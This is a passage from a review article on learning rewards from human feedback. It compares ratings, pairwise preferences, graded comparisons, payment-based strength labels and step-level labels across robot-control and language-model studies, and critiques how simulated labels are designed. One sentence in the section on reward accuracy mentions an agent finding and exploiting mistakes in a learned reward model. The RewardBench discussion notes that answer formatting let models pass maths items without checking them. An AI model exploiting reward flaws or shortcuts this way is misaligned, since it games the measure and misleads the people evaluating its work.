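| Double pendulum | Program | 9,212 | 8,486 | 0.31 |
| Cheetah | Program | 3,638 | 1,746 | 0.07 |
| Reaching arm | Seven people | −27.7 | −44.6 | 0.005 |
| Hopping robot | Six people | 1,410 | 724 | 0.006 |

R4's final scores were higher in every case, and on the pendulum and the cheetah it also learned significantly faster. Rating mistakes affected it much less on the pendulum, where a program moved some of the ratings into a neighbouring class. R4 with 80% of its ratings altered did about as well as Rating-based RL with 10% altered.

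The eight-person study did not ask anyone for preferences, so it can't show which format is better. Participants reported an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, which suggests that rating is easy, but comparing might have scored just as low. The researchers introduced the survey late, and the first three participants did not complete it.

Scores can work better if the learner turns them into preferences. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) reused data from 50 people who had given continuous scores between −1 and 1 while watching agents learn three visual games. An earlier method, GUIDE, trains a reward model to predict these scores. Ji and Chen instead took every ten consecutive scores, which cover five seconds, and compared the scored clips in all 45 possible pairs. They treated the clip with the higher score as preferred, but counted a difference of less than 5% of the range as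 a tie. They then fitted a reward model to these preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss.

The converted scores trained better agents than GUIDE on all three games when the researchers used only the 15 people who did best on cognitive tests. With all 50 people, the scores trained slightly worse agents than GUIDE on one game, a treasure hunt.

Evaluators' standards change over time, which probably explains why converting their scores into comparisons can help. Ji and Chen found that nearly identical behaviour often received very different scores at different times. An evaluator may reward exploration early on and later expect the agent to head for the goal. Scores given within five seconds of each other mostly share the same standard. But evaluators in this study never compared two clips, so the results support using a comparative loss with live scores but don't show that asking people for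 comparisons works better than asking for scores.

### What counts as one label?

Kharyal and colleagues gave every method the same number of labels, counting a comparison and a rating as one label each, even though a labeller making a comparison watches two clips instead of one. Whether this favours ratings or preferences depends on what is scarce. The table compares 100 labels of each kind, using the labelling speeds from White and colleagues' study.

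| Measure | 100 ratings in ten classes | 100 preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Clips watched | 100 | 200 |
| Labelling time | 7 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Most information possible | 332 bits | 100 bits |

If people's time is the limit, this way of counting favours preferences by allowing them more of it, but R4 still won. However, the figure for rating time is probably too low, since White and colleagues measured it with two classes and choosing among ten should take longer.

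Comparing the formats at an equal number of labels favours ratings with many classes, because each rating can carry more information than a binary preference. R4's simulated rater sorted early clips into 13 to 17 classes on the six tasks, which allows about four bits per rating. White and colleagues' simulations gave ratings and preferences the same number of queries, but their user study fixed the labelling time instead, which is closer to how a researcher would pay for labels. The user study also gave both formats the same number of options, which is a fairer test of whether absolute judgement helps.

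### Six kinds of feedback in ten environments

Metz and colleagues ran a broader comparison in their 2025 study of several feedback types. The ten environments were six simulated robots that run, walk, hop or swim, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks. A program produced six kinds of feedback:

- Ratings of clips from 1 to 10.
- Comparisons between two clips.
- Demonstrations by an expert agent.
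- Corrections, in which the expert agent does better from the same starting point as a clip.
- Descriptions, which give a number to a group of similar states and actions.
- Descriptive preferences, which compare two such groups.

The researchers used 10,000 clips or groups for each kind of feedback and repeated the whole process with five datasets. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, but demonstrations worked best for the swimmer. In three environments, agents trained on some kinds of feedback performed as well as the expert agents. Agents for the swimmer and the four-legged ant did much worse than those trained with the true reward.

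Metz and colleagues conclude that other kinds of feedback can match or surpass comparisons, contrary to the common view that comparisons are best. Their conclusion is fair, but they used 10,000 labels, far more than most studies collect from people. Christiano and colleagues, for example, used 700 human comparisons for their robot tasks. A format that provides more information per label would help most when labels are scarce, so its advantage could easily go undetected in this experiment.

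### How simulated labels can favour one format

The program produced the descriptions in this experiment by sorting all recorded states and actions into 10,000 groups and labelling each group with its average true reward. No person could provide labels this precise. The learner therefore received something close to the reward function itself and did not have to work out which of 50 steps deserved the credit. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such labels from people would be difficult.

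Simulated ratings benefit from well-placed class boundaries. Kharyal and colleagues set the boundaries by hand for each task, using the scale of the true reward. For the standing two-legged robot, the early scale had boundaries at returns of 130, 140, 150, 160 and 170, but only one below 130. For the humanoid, the lowest class ended at a return of 0.01. With these boundaries, the learner can detect tiny early improvements that a person watching a clip would probably miss. R4 had its largest lead on the humanoid task.

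A program also applies the same standard throughout, which removes the drift that Ji and Chen found and, with it, one of the main reasons to prefer comparisons.

Other choices favour preferences. Metz and colleagues left out the pairs of clips that people would find hardest to judge, those whose returns differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. They applied no such filter to ratings, so clips near a class boundary stayed in the data.

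Researchers who add mistakes to simulated labels must choose how to generate them. Metz and colleagues added random errors to the returns of both clips and computed the preference from the altered returns. Suppose two clips deserve scores of 3 and 8, and each score has an error with a standard deviation of 2.5. If we ignore the limits of the scale, the simulated label favors the wrong clip 8% of the time, compared with 39% for clips that deserve 3 and 4.

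This method realistically makes close pairs harder to judge, but Metz and colleagues note that it may underestimate human error because it leaves out slips such as pressing the wrong key. It also assumes that people compare clips by scoring both and subtracting, which Shah and colleagues' results contradict. It may therefore make simulated preferences too noisy relative to ratings.

With these errors, the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons became considerably less accurate, while those learned from descriptions lost less accuracy. The effect on the agents was less consistent. Moderate noise sometimes even improved them, especially with corrections, perhaps because it kept the reward model from fitting tiny differences between clips too closely.

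The noise settings can also differ between formats. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated preferences and five-class ratings on small grid worlds and control tasks. As printed, its formulas make the simulated comparer five times as sensitive to a difference in return as the simulated rater. If one clip earns 0.2 more per step than another, the comparer picks it 73% of the time. With a class boundary halfway between the same two clips, the rater puts the better one above it only 52% of the time. Any advantage for preferences in such a test may reflect this difference in noise.

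Both kinds of simulated label use the true reward to define good behaviour. People sometimes disagree with that reward, as most volunteers did in one kind of comparison in *Residual Reward Models*, and simulations can't show which format captures such disagreements better.

### A more accurate reward may not train a better agent

Metz and colleagues found only a weak link between how closely a learned reward matches the true one and how well the agents trained on it perform. For the ant, learned rewards correlated strongly with the true reward on held-out recordings, but the agents did poorly. For the humanoid, the correlations were lower, yet some agents came close to the expert. Comparing feedback formats by reward accuracy alone would take much less computation than training agents, but it may not show which format produces better ones.

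R4's results include a similar case. Kharyal and colleagues measured how similarly the learned and true rewards ranked an agent's attempts, on a scale where 1 means the same order. On the cheetah, R4's reward scored 0.60 and those of the three preference methods scored between 0.81 and 0.88, but R4's agents finished about 50% higher than the best preference method's agents. The comparison is imperfect because each method's reward was measured on the attempts from its own training.

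The link is weak for at least two reasons. The correlation is measured only on recorded behaviour, and a new agent can find and exploit mistakes that the reward model makes elsewhere. Conversely, two reward functions can score individual steps very differently and still have the same best policy, as with potential-based shaping. Comparing feedback formats therefore requires training agents, ideally several per condition.

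### Do ratings and preferences work better together?

Different kinds of feedback might make up for one another's weaknesses. Metz and colleagues combined them in the simplest way, by training a reward model on each of the six kinds and averaging the predictions. They also tried giving more weight to models whose predictions were more certain. The combination matched the best single kind of feedback on the cheetah, but on a two-legged walker it did no better than the average of the single kinds, and sometimes worse.

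If one model's rewards vary by 0.1 and another's by 10, their average mostly follows the second. So in a preliminary experiment on the cheetah, the researchers first put all the models on a common scale. Every pair of feedback types that excluded corrections then did better than either type alone. Corrections had performed worst by themselves, and including them pulled the combinations down, since a common scale gives a poor model as much influence as a good one.

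Baur and colleagues instead train one reward model on all the labels, multiplying the labels' probabilities as Jeon and colleagues do. The labels share a single reward from the start, so their scales don't have to be reconciled afterwards. They combined preferences, ratings, demonstrations and "stops", in which a simulated supervisor interrupts bad behaviour. They scored the resulting policies on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward. Policies trained with the single model scored between 94 and 100 on three grid worlds and a lunar-landing task. Policies trained on the average of separate reward models scored 94 on one grid world and between 47 and 60 on the other three tasks.

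The study also shows how much of the benefit of combining formats comes from having more labels. In the first three columns of results below, agents that learn from both formats get twice as many labels as agents that learn from one. In the last three, both get the same total.

| Task | Preferences | Ratings | Both, twice the labels | Preferences, fixed total | Ratings, fixed total | Both, fixed total |
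|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 41.1 | 91.9 | 59.0 | 61.6 | 64.9 |
| Grid with sparse reward | 80.0 | 58.8 | 82.3 | 70.0 | 64.7 | 58.8 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 60.4 | 90.0 | 74.5 | 59.2 | 75.5 |
| Swinging up a two-part arm | 74.4 | 99.2 | 84.3 | 98.3 | 99.8 | 97.5 |
| Balancing a pole | 92.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 47.5 | 56.6 | 73.3 | 47.5 | 56.6 | 41.2 |

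When each kind of feedback had its own label limit, preferences did better in the grid worlds and ratings did better in the three control tasks. Using both together did better than either alone on four tasks. When the total was fixed at 64 labels (256 for the spacecraft), using both was better on only two tasks, and by small margins. Most of the gaps between preferences and ratings also shrank. If the reported spreads are standard errors, none of the remaining gaps reaches two standard errors.

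The scores also vary erratically with the number of labels. On the two-part arm, agents trained on preferences scored 98 with 64 labels but only 74 with 256. More labels should not make an agent that much worse, so the training settings or chance probably affected the scores more than the labels did.

Mixing kinds of feedback can protect agents when one source is bad. When Baur and colleagues made the simulated preferences almost random, the score of agents that learned only from preferences fell from 80 to 20 in the sparse-reward grid. The score of agents that learned from all four kinds of feedback fell only from 100 to 90. Corrupted demonstrations lowered that score much further, to 50.

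Voting also avoids the problem of scale. In the second half of their study, Ji and Chen trained a separate reward model for each person and had the models vote on which of two clips was better. The share of votes became the label for a new reward model, so a 70–30 split counted as a mild preference. Because each model contributes only its choice, it doesn't matter if one person gives higher scores than another.

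Voting trained the best agents on all three games, and on two of them it beat a reward designed by experts. On the two more complex games, agents did worse when the researchers pooled everyone's data to train one model than when they used voting, so the advantage doesn't come only from having more data.

### Keypoints are missing from these tests

No published study appears to compare keypoint labels directly with preferences or ratings. Yuan and colleagues did not do so in their maze experiment, and a fair comparison is hard to design because keypoints do not include rewards.

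*HELP* (2026), a method for improving robot policies, uses a related label that would be easier to test. Software proposes key frames from the robot's movements, and annotators add, remove or change them. The annotators also give each frame a progress value, which can be negative, and explain in writing what went right or wrong. Unlike bare keypoints, these labels evaluate the behaviour, so a researcher could fit a reward model to them and compare it with models trained on preferences or ratings of the same recordings.

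## Does the comparison come out the same for language models?

In tests on control tasks, agents trained on ratings mostly did as well as or better than agents trained on preferences. Ratings also did slightly better than binary preferences in the closest test on language models, but the gap almost disappeared when the preference labels recorded how much better the preferred answer was. Much of the recent debate is therefore about whether preference labels should include this information.

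### From clips to written answers

For a language model, the state is the prompt (the question and any conversation before it) and the action is the whole answer. The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that gives each answer a single number. Because the whole answer is one action, a label doesn't have to be divided among 200 steps, but the number also doesn't show which sentence was responsible for it.

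Annotators nearly always compare two answers to the same prompt, so their preferences don't set a common zero point for rewards across prompts. This does no harm when the reward trains a language model, because the model can't choose its prompts. It does matter when someone wants to keep only the good answers in a large collection. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) recommends reward models trained on ratings for this, because their scores mostly stay within the annotators' scale of 0 to 4. The scores of the paper's best preference-trained model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7.

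Reading also takes much longer than watching a two-second clip. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset by Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), the average answer has about 1,700 characters and the conversation before it about 2,600. Comparing two answers therefore means reading roughly 1,000 words, which takes four minutes at an ordinary pace. But the annotator reads the conversation only once, so comparing two answers requires only about 40% more reading than rating one, whereas comparing two robot clips doubles the viewing.

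More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions labelled that dataset, with three to five people per pair. They differ in expertise and in what they value, so a researcher has to decide whether the reward should represent the preferences of the average person, a group or each individual, as Liu and colleagues point out in their survey for statisticians. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, describe how one choice also combines helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity into a single signal, so a reward model may learn to favour long or polite answers instead of good ones.

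### The same answers, rated and compared

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, ran the closest like-for-like test. Annotators read a prompt and two answers, and rated each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better answer, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and gave a reason. They could not call a tie, but could declare both answers invalid.

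The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements for each pair. They discarded the 10% of pairs on which even these three differed widely, and another 22% whose average rounded to zero, leaving 6,766 pairs for training. Agreement on direction and strength, measured by weighted kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.49 before this filtering and 0.88 after it, and the higher figure is mostly a result of the filtering itself.

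They trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model ranks the better answer higher, averaged over four categories.

| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Squared error on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
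| Squared error on all five ratings | 92.4 |
| Bradley-Terry, direction only | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, loss multiplied by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then Bradley-Terry, direction only | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then Bradley-Terry, loss multiplied by strength | 93.7 |

Ratings beat plain choices by 1.5 points but strength-weighted choices by only 0.3, or about nine pairs. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the label. That seems right for these data. Using both formats gave the best result, and extrapolating the change in the model's parameters then raised it to 94.1.

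The two kinds of label were not independent, because the same people gave both in one sitting and always rated first. Rating five aspects first may have made their comparisons better than usual. The comparisons still added information, since 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings had a consistent winner. The test also measured only the reward model's accuracy, which predicted the agents' performance poorly in the control tasks.

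### What reward-model builders did next

These scores are now out of date. By May 2025 the top models scored above 95% on RewardBench, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* stopped using it because it was saturated and flawed. In RewardBench's maths questions, for example, the correct answers were formatted differently from the wrong ones, so a reward model could pick them without checking the maths.

The new dataset contains 40,476 pairs with graded comparisons and short written reasons. Reward models trained on it reached 82.4% on a harder benchmark, RM-Bench, where the previous best was 70.1%. The gain can't be attributed to the label format, because the dataset is also four times the size of its predecessor and used specialists for science and code.

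Other recent projects also rely on comparisons, though several combine them with a rating scale. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) samples a group of answers, scores every pair from −2 to +2, and rewards each answer with its average margin over the others. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a model on pairs, but the model outputs a probability for each level of an ordered rating scale.

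*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) converted scientists' ratings of research hypotheses into pairs. It paired only hypotheses rated by the same scientist, so a strict scientist's scores were never compared with a lenient one's. The resulting model predicted about 61% of held-out choices. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had found such converted ratings comparatively poor for training, whereas Ji and Chen found that conversion helped with live scores in games. Conversion probably helps most when an annotator's standards drift, which is less of a problem if the annotator rates two answers one after the other.

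### How often do ratings and comparisons disagree?

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo rate single answers from 1 to 7 and, independently, compare the same answers in pairs, with "equal" allowed. The researchers then checked whether the answer with the higher rating also won the comparison. The two labels disagreed in 59.4% of 500 pairs for people and 58% of 42,000 pairs for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The table gives the percentage of pairs for people.

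| | Compared: equal | Compared: first better | Compared: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| First rated higher | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Second rated higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

In most of these disagreements, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. The two formats picked opposite winners in only 14% of pairs. Even so, labels with these totals would agree 33% of the time by chance, so 41% agreement is not impressive.

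People also disagree when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth annotator's choices with the majority choice of three others, giving half a point when only one of the two was "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same rule, the ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63% of the time, so switching formats may add little to the disagreement that already exists between people.

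People don't always agree with their own earlier judgments either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether users like answers that draw on their personal history, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time.

Bansal and colleagues believe that people also look for different things when rating answers than when comparing them, but their account is inconsistent. The abstract reports that annotators rated dense answers higher but preferred accurate ones when comparing. In the main example, however, annotators preferred the dense answer when comparing and marked it down when rating.

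Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on each kind of label from GPT-3.5-Turbo and used each model to pick the best of 64 answers. People then judged these picks against another model's answers on 553 questions. When people compared the answers, the win rate rose from 33.9% for a random pick to 39.2% with the rating-trained reward model and 45.1% with the comparison-trained one. When people rated the answers instead, the rating-trained model improved on a random pick by 5.0 points and the comparison-trained one by 4.3. Bansal and colleagues interpret this as each test favouring the model trained on the same kind of label. The 0.7-point difference in the rating test is far too small to support that claim for ratings. The 5.9-point difference in the comparison test is more convincing, and it suggests that a researcher who tests only with comparisons may overestimate the benefit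 of training on them.

### Can binary choices settle a trade-off?

Suppose someone asks an assistant for a safe dose of a medicine and for a birthday message. Model A gives the right dose and a dull message. Model B gets the dose wrong but writes a charming message. The person prefers A's answer to the first question and B's answer to the second, so the labels show one win each. Now compare two people who would both give these labels:

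| | Worth of A's better dose answer | Worth of B's better message | Better model overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who needs the medicine | $5 | $1 | A, by $4 |
| Person who already knows the dose | $1 | $5 | B, by $4 |

An algorithm given only the choices must return the same model for both people, so one of them doesn't get the model they prefer. More choices of this kind don't help. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) use this construction in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* to prove that no algorithm can always find the preferred model from binary choices alone.

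The problem arises only if no available model does well on both questions. Such trade-offs occur in training. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

One objection is that the Bradley-Terry model does recover preference strength, because people choose more consistently when the difference is larger. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes this argument and adds that a network's tendency to generalise also helps it learn strength from binary labels. The proof avoids this objection by assuming that every choice correctly identifies the better answer. If choices were noisy and followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, enough data would reveal the differences in reward.

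Whitfill and Slocum reply that consistency is the wrong measure of importance. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and the same is true of dangerous medical advice, so a Bradley-Terry fit would treat the two improvements as equally large. I think this reply is right, and it applies most strongly to large differences, where choices are nearly unanimous and give almost no information about size.

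Their remedy is to ask annotators how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. If the stated amount for replacing answer $y$ with $y'$ is $w$, the reward model minimises

$$\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2$$

where $x$ is the prompt. The label is still relative, but it has a size. Whitfill and Slocum collected these amounts for over 25,000 pairs from five annotators, who said that each label took 6% to 10% longer than a plain choice. Nobody actually paid anything.

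In the most direct test, annotators compared two models that differed on only three prompts. They put a price on the difference for each prompt, then chose the model they preferred overall. A version of DPO fitted to the prices put more weight on the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. This supports the argument, though annotators may have chosen the overall winner by adding up the three prices they had just given.

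A second test used exact differences in reward from an existing reward model in place of human payments. The payment version earned 50% more reward than ordinary DPO. With error-free labels, that result shows only that strength is useful if you can get it. The third test used the real payments to train a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | DPO fitted to payments |
|---|---|---|
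| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The results match the argument's prediction, with gains on important differences and losses on style. But both models favour the preferred answer only slightly more than half the time, and the table gives no margins of error, so this evidence for strength is much weaker than the theoretical case.

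### Are strength judgements too noisy to use?

Random noise is less of a problem than it may seem, because random errors average out over many prompts. In the medicine example, if each stated amount has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of $2, the total favours the wrong model 8% of the time. With a standard deviation of $10, it does so 39% of the time, which is very poor but still better than the 50% error rate with binary labels.

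Differences between people don't average out so easily. Suppose one annotator prices the dose answer, another prices the message, and the first states only a tenth of what the second would for the same benefit. The dose answer is then priced at $0.50 and the message at $1, and the wrong model wins however often they repeat the exercise. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation, which removes such differences in scale. It also removes any real difference in how much people care, because the labels can't be used to tell whether someone who states large amounts is exaggerating or has more at stake. In their theory, they avoid the question by assuming the preferences belong to a single model developer.

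Ratings in words, like ratings in dollars, can depend on who gives them. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators from one company most often chose "better" for one answer or the other, while the average judgements from a second company clustered around a tie. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the first company trained its annotators to be decisive, but the second company's prompts, which were not in English, may also have been easier.

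Some evidence suggests that stated strength of preference is informative. In the repeated comparisons for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people stuck with 74% of their 46 "much better" choices and 59% of their 29 "slightly better" ones, though chance could explain the gap. The researchers used strength as a filter, training and testing their reward model only on the "much better" pairs. Meta's Llama 3 team also filtered by strength, keeping the top two of four levels, treating them as the same, and discarding the rest.

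Whether numerical judgments work better than binary preferences depends on the noise threshold that Shah and colleagues derived for scores, and nobody seems to have measured that threshold for written answers.

### Graded comparisons

A graded comparison is a cheaper way to record strength, since the annotator only picks a phrase such as "slightly better". Researchers have adapted the Bradley-Terry loss to these phrases in several ways. Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer a lead of 1:

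| Loss | "Slightly better" | "Much better" | Lead it aims for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 0.31 | 0.31 | As large as possible |
| Subtract a margin of 1 or 3 from the lead | 0.69 | 2.13 | As large as possible |
| Multiply the loss by 1 or 3 | 0.31 | 0.94 | As large as possible |
| Use 0.75 or 1 as the target probability | 0.56 | 0.31 | 1.1 for "slightly", as large as possible for "much" |

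Only the target probabilities ever correct the model when a lead is too large. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives them a precise meaning. It suggests telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer this answer. It assumes only that the average label for a pair equals the true share of people who prefer the first answer.

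Finer labels then have less random variation. If 80% of people prefer answer A, a binary label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of 0.16. If "equal" is a third option and the label is 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in the rest, the average is still 0.8 but the variance is 0.06. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that finer labels reduce Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a model can fit random noise.

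They tested this with labels simulated from a large reward model and averaged the results over five training runs. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, whose questions differ from those used in training.

| Label | 1-billion-parameter Llama | 2-billion-parameter Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

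Most of the gain comes from allowing "equal". On questions like those in training, the format made almost no difference. A second experiment varied the share of ties in a training set of fixed size. Up to 75% ties did little harm and brought no consistent gain on RewardBench, but with only ties the reward model learned nothing. The study of scientists' ratings found that leaving ties out improved accuracy. A simulated tie means the two options really are close, but a person may choose a tie just because they can't decide.

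These labels don't solve Whitfill and Slocum's problem. A target probability measures what share of people would agree with a preference, not how much the difference matters, so the comparison involving a spelling mistake and the one involving dangerous medical advice would both get a label near 1.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, let the data determine what each phrase means. Their model has thresholds $\zeta$ that divide the possible leads into intervals, much as White and colleagues' boundaries divide returns into rating classes. If $s$ is the predicted lead and $\sigma$ the logistic function, the probability of a phrase is

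$$\sigma(\zeta_{\text{upper}} - s) - \sigma(\zeta_{\text{lower}} - s)$$

With thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and their negatives for the other answer, a lead of 1 gives "equal" a probability of 20%, "slightly better" 24%, "better" 26% and "much better" 12%. The remaining 18% goes to phrases that favour the other answer. Training fits the thresholds and rewards together, with a penalty that stops both from growing without limit.

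They tested the method on human labels from the two HelpSteer datasets. The table gives average RewardBench scores.

| Dataset and base model | Learned thresholds | Margin | Multiplied loss | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 84.3 | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 77.9 | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 80.7 | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 |
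| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 74.9 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 76.4 | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 |

Learned thresholds have the best average but win only three of the six rows, and two runners-up each beat them by a few points on at least one base model. Without repeated runs, it's hard to tell how much of this is chance. The result on hedging is more useful. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved some or all of the labels by one level, the Llama score stayed between 80.8 and 84.6. The thresholds can adjust for a habit that runs through a whole dataset, but one set of thresholds can't adjust for annotators whose habits differ.

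### Marking the first wrong step

The nearest thing to a keypoint in written work is a label on a single step of reasoning. Take this solution to $3(x+2) - x = 18$:

1. $3x + 6 - x = 18$
2. $2x + 6 = 18$
3. $2x = 24$
4. $x = 12$

An annotator marks step 3, where the writer added 6 instead of subtracting it. This label means that steps 1 and 2 are right and step 3 is wrong. Step 4 follows correctly from the false result in step 3, so the label doesn't classify it as right or wrong. A "wrong" label on the whole solution would count equally against all four steps.

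Keypoint labels and step labels both mark moments, but only step labels record whether a step is correct. A reward model can be trained directly on these judgments, which other people can usually check. However, step labels don't show the language model where to go next, as a predicted keypoint does for an agent in a maze.

The best-known test is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023). People labelled about 800,000 steps in a model's solutions to competition-style maths problems, stopping at the first mistake in each solution. A reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution for 78% of test problems, compared with 72% for one trained only on whether the final answer was right. The two models had different training sets, so the type of label may not explain the whole gap.

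Step labels add less when a correct result already implies sound reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that language models rarely reach the right answer to a maths problem through invalid reasoning. A correct result is weaker evidence of sound reasoning when a model critiques two answers and then chooses the better one, because a guess is right half the time. On a measure of mismatch between critique and choice, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 34%, even though their final choices were correct.

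An AI judge made these assessments by comparing each critique with one written by a person. The judge was right on 45 of 49 hand-labelled examples.

Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore use people's written critiques as a training signal. A model earns nothing for a wrong choice, 1 point for a correct one, and a bonus if its critique also makes the same main points as the human's. This worked better than rewarding the choice alone for two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Because human critiques are expensive, the researchers also train a second model to predict the bonus where no human critique exists.

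Results depend on how the model uses such explanations. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, models trained to write out the annotators' reasons before choosing scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while models trained to output only the choice scored 90.0. The later method uses the human critique only to check whether the model noticed what mattered, which is close to what a keypoint label records, and doesn't train the model to imitate the critique's wording.
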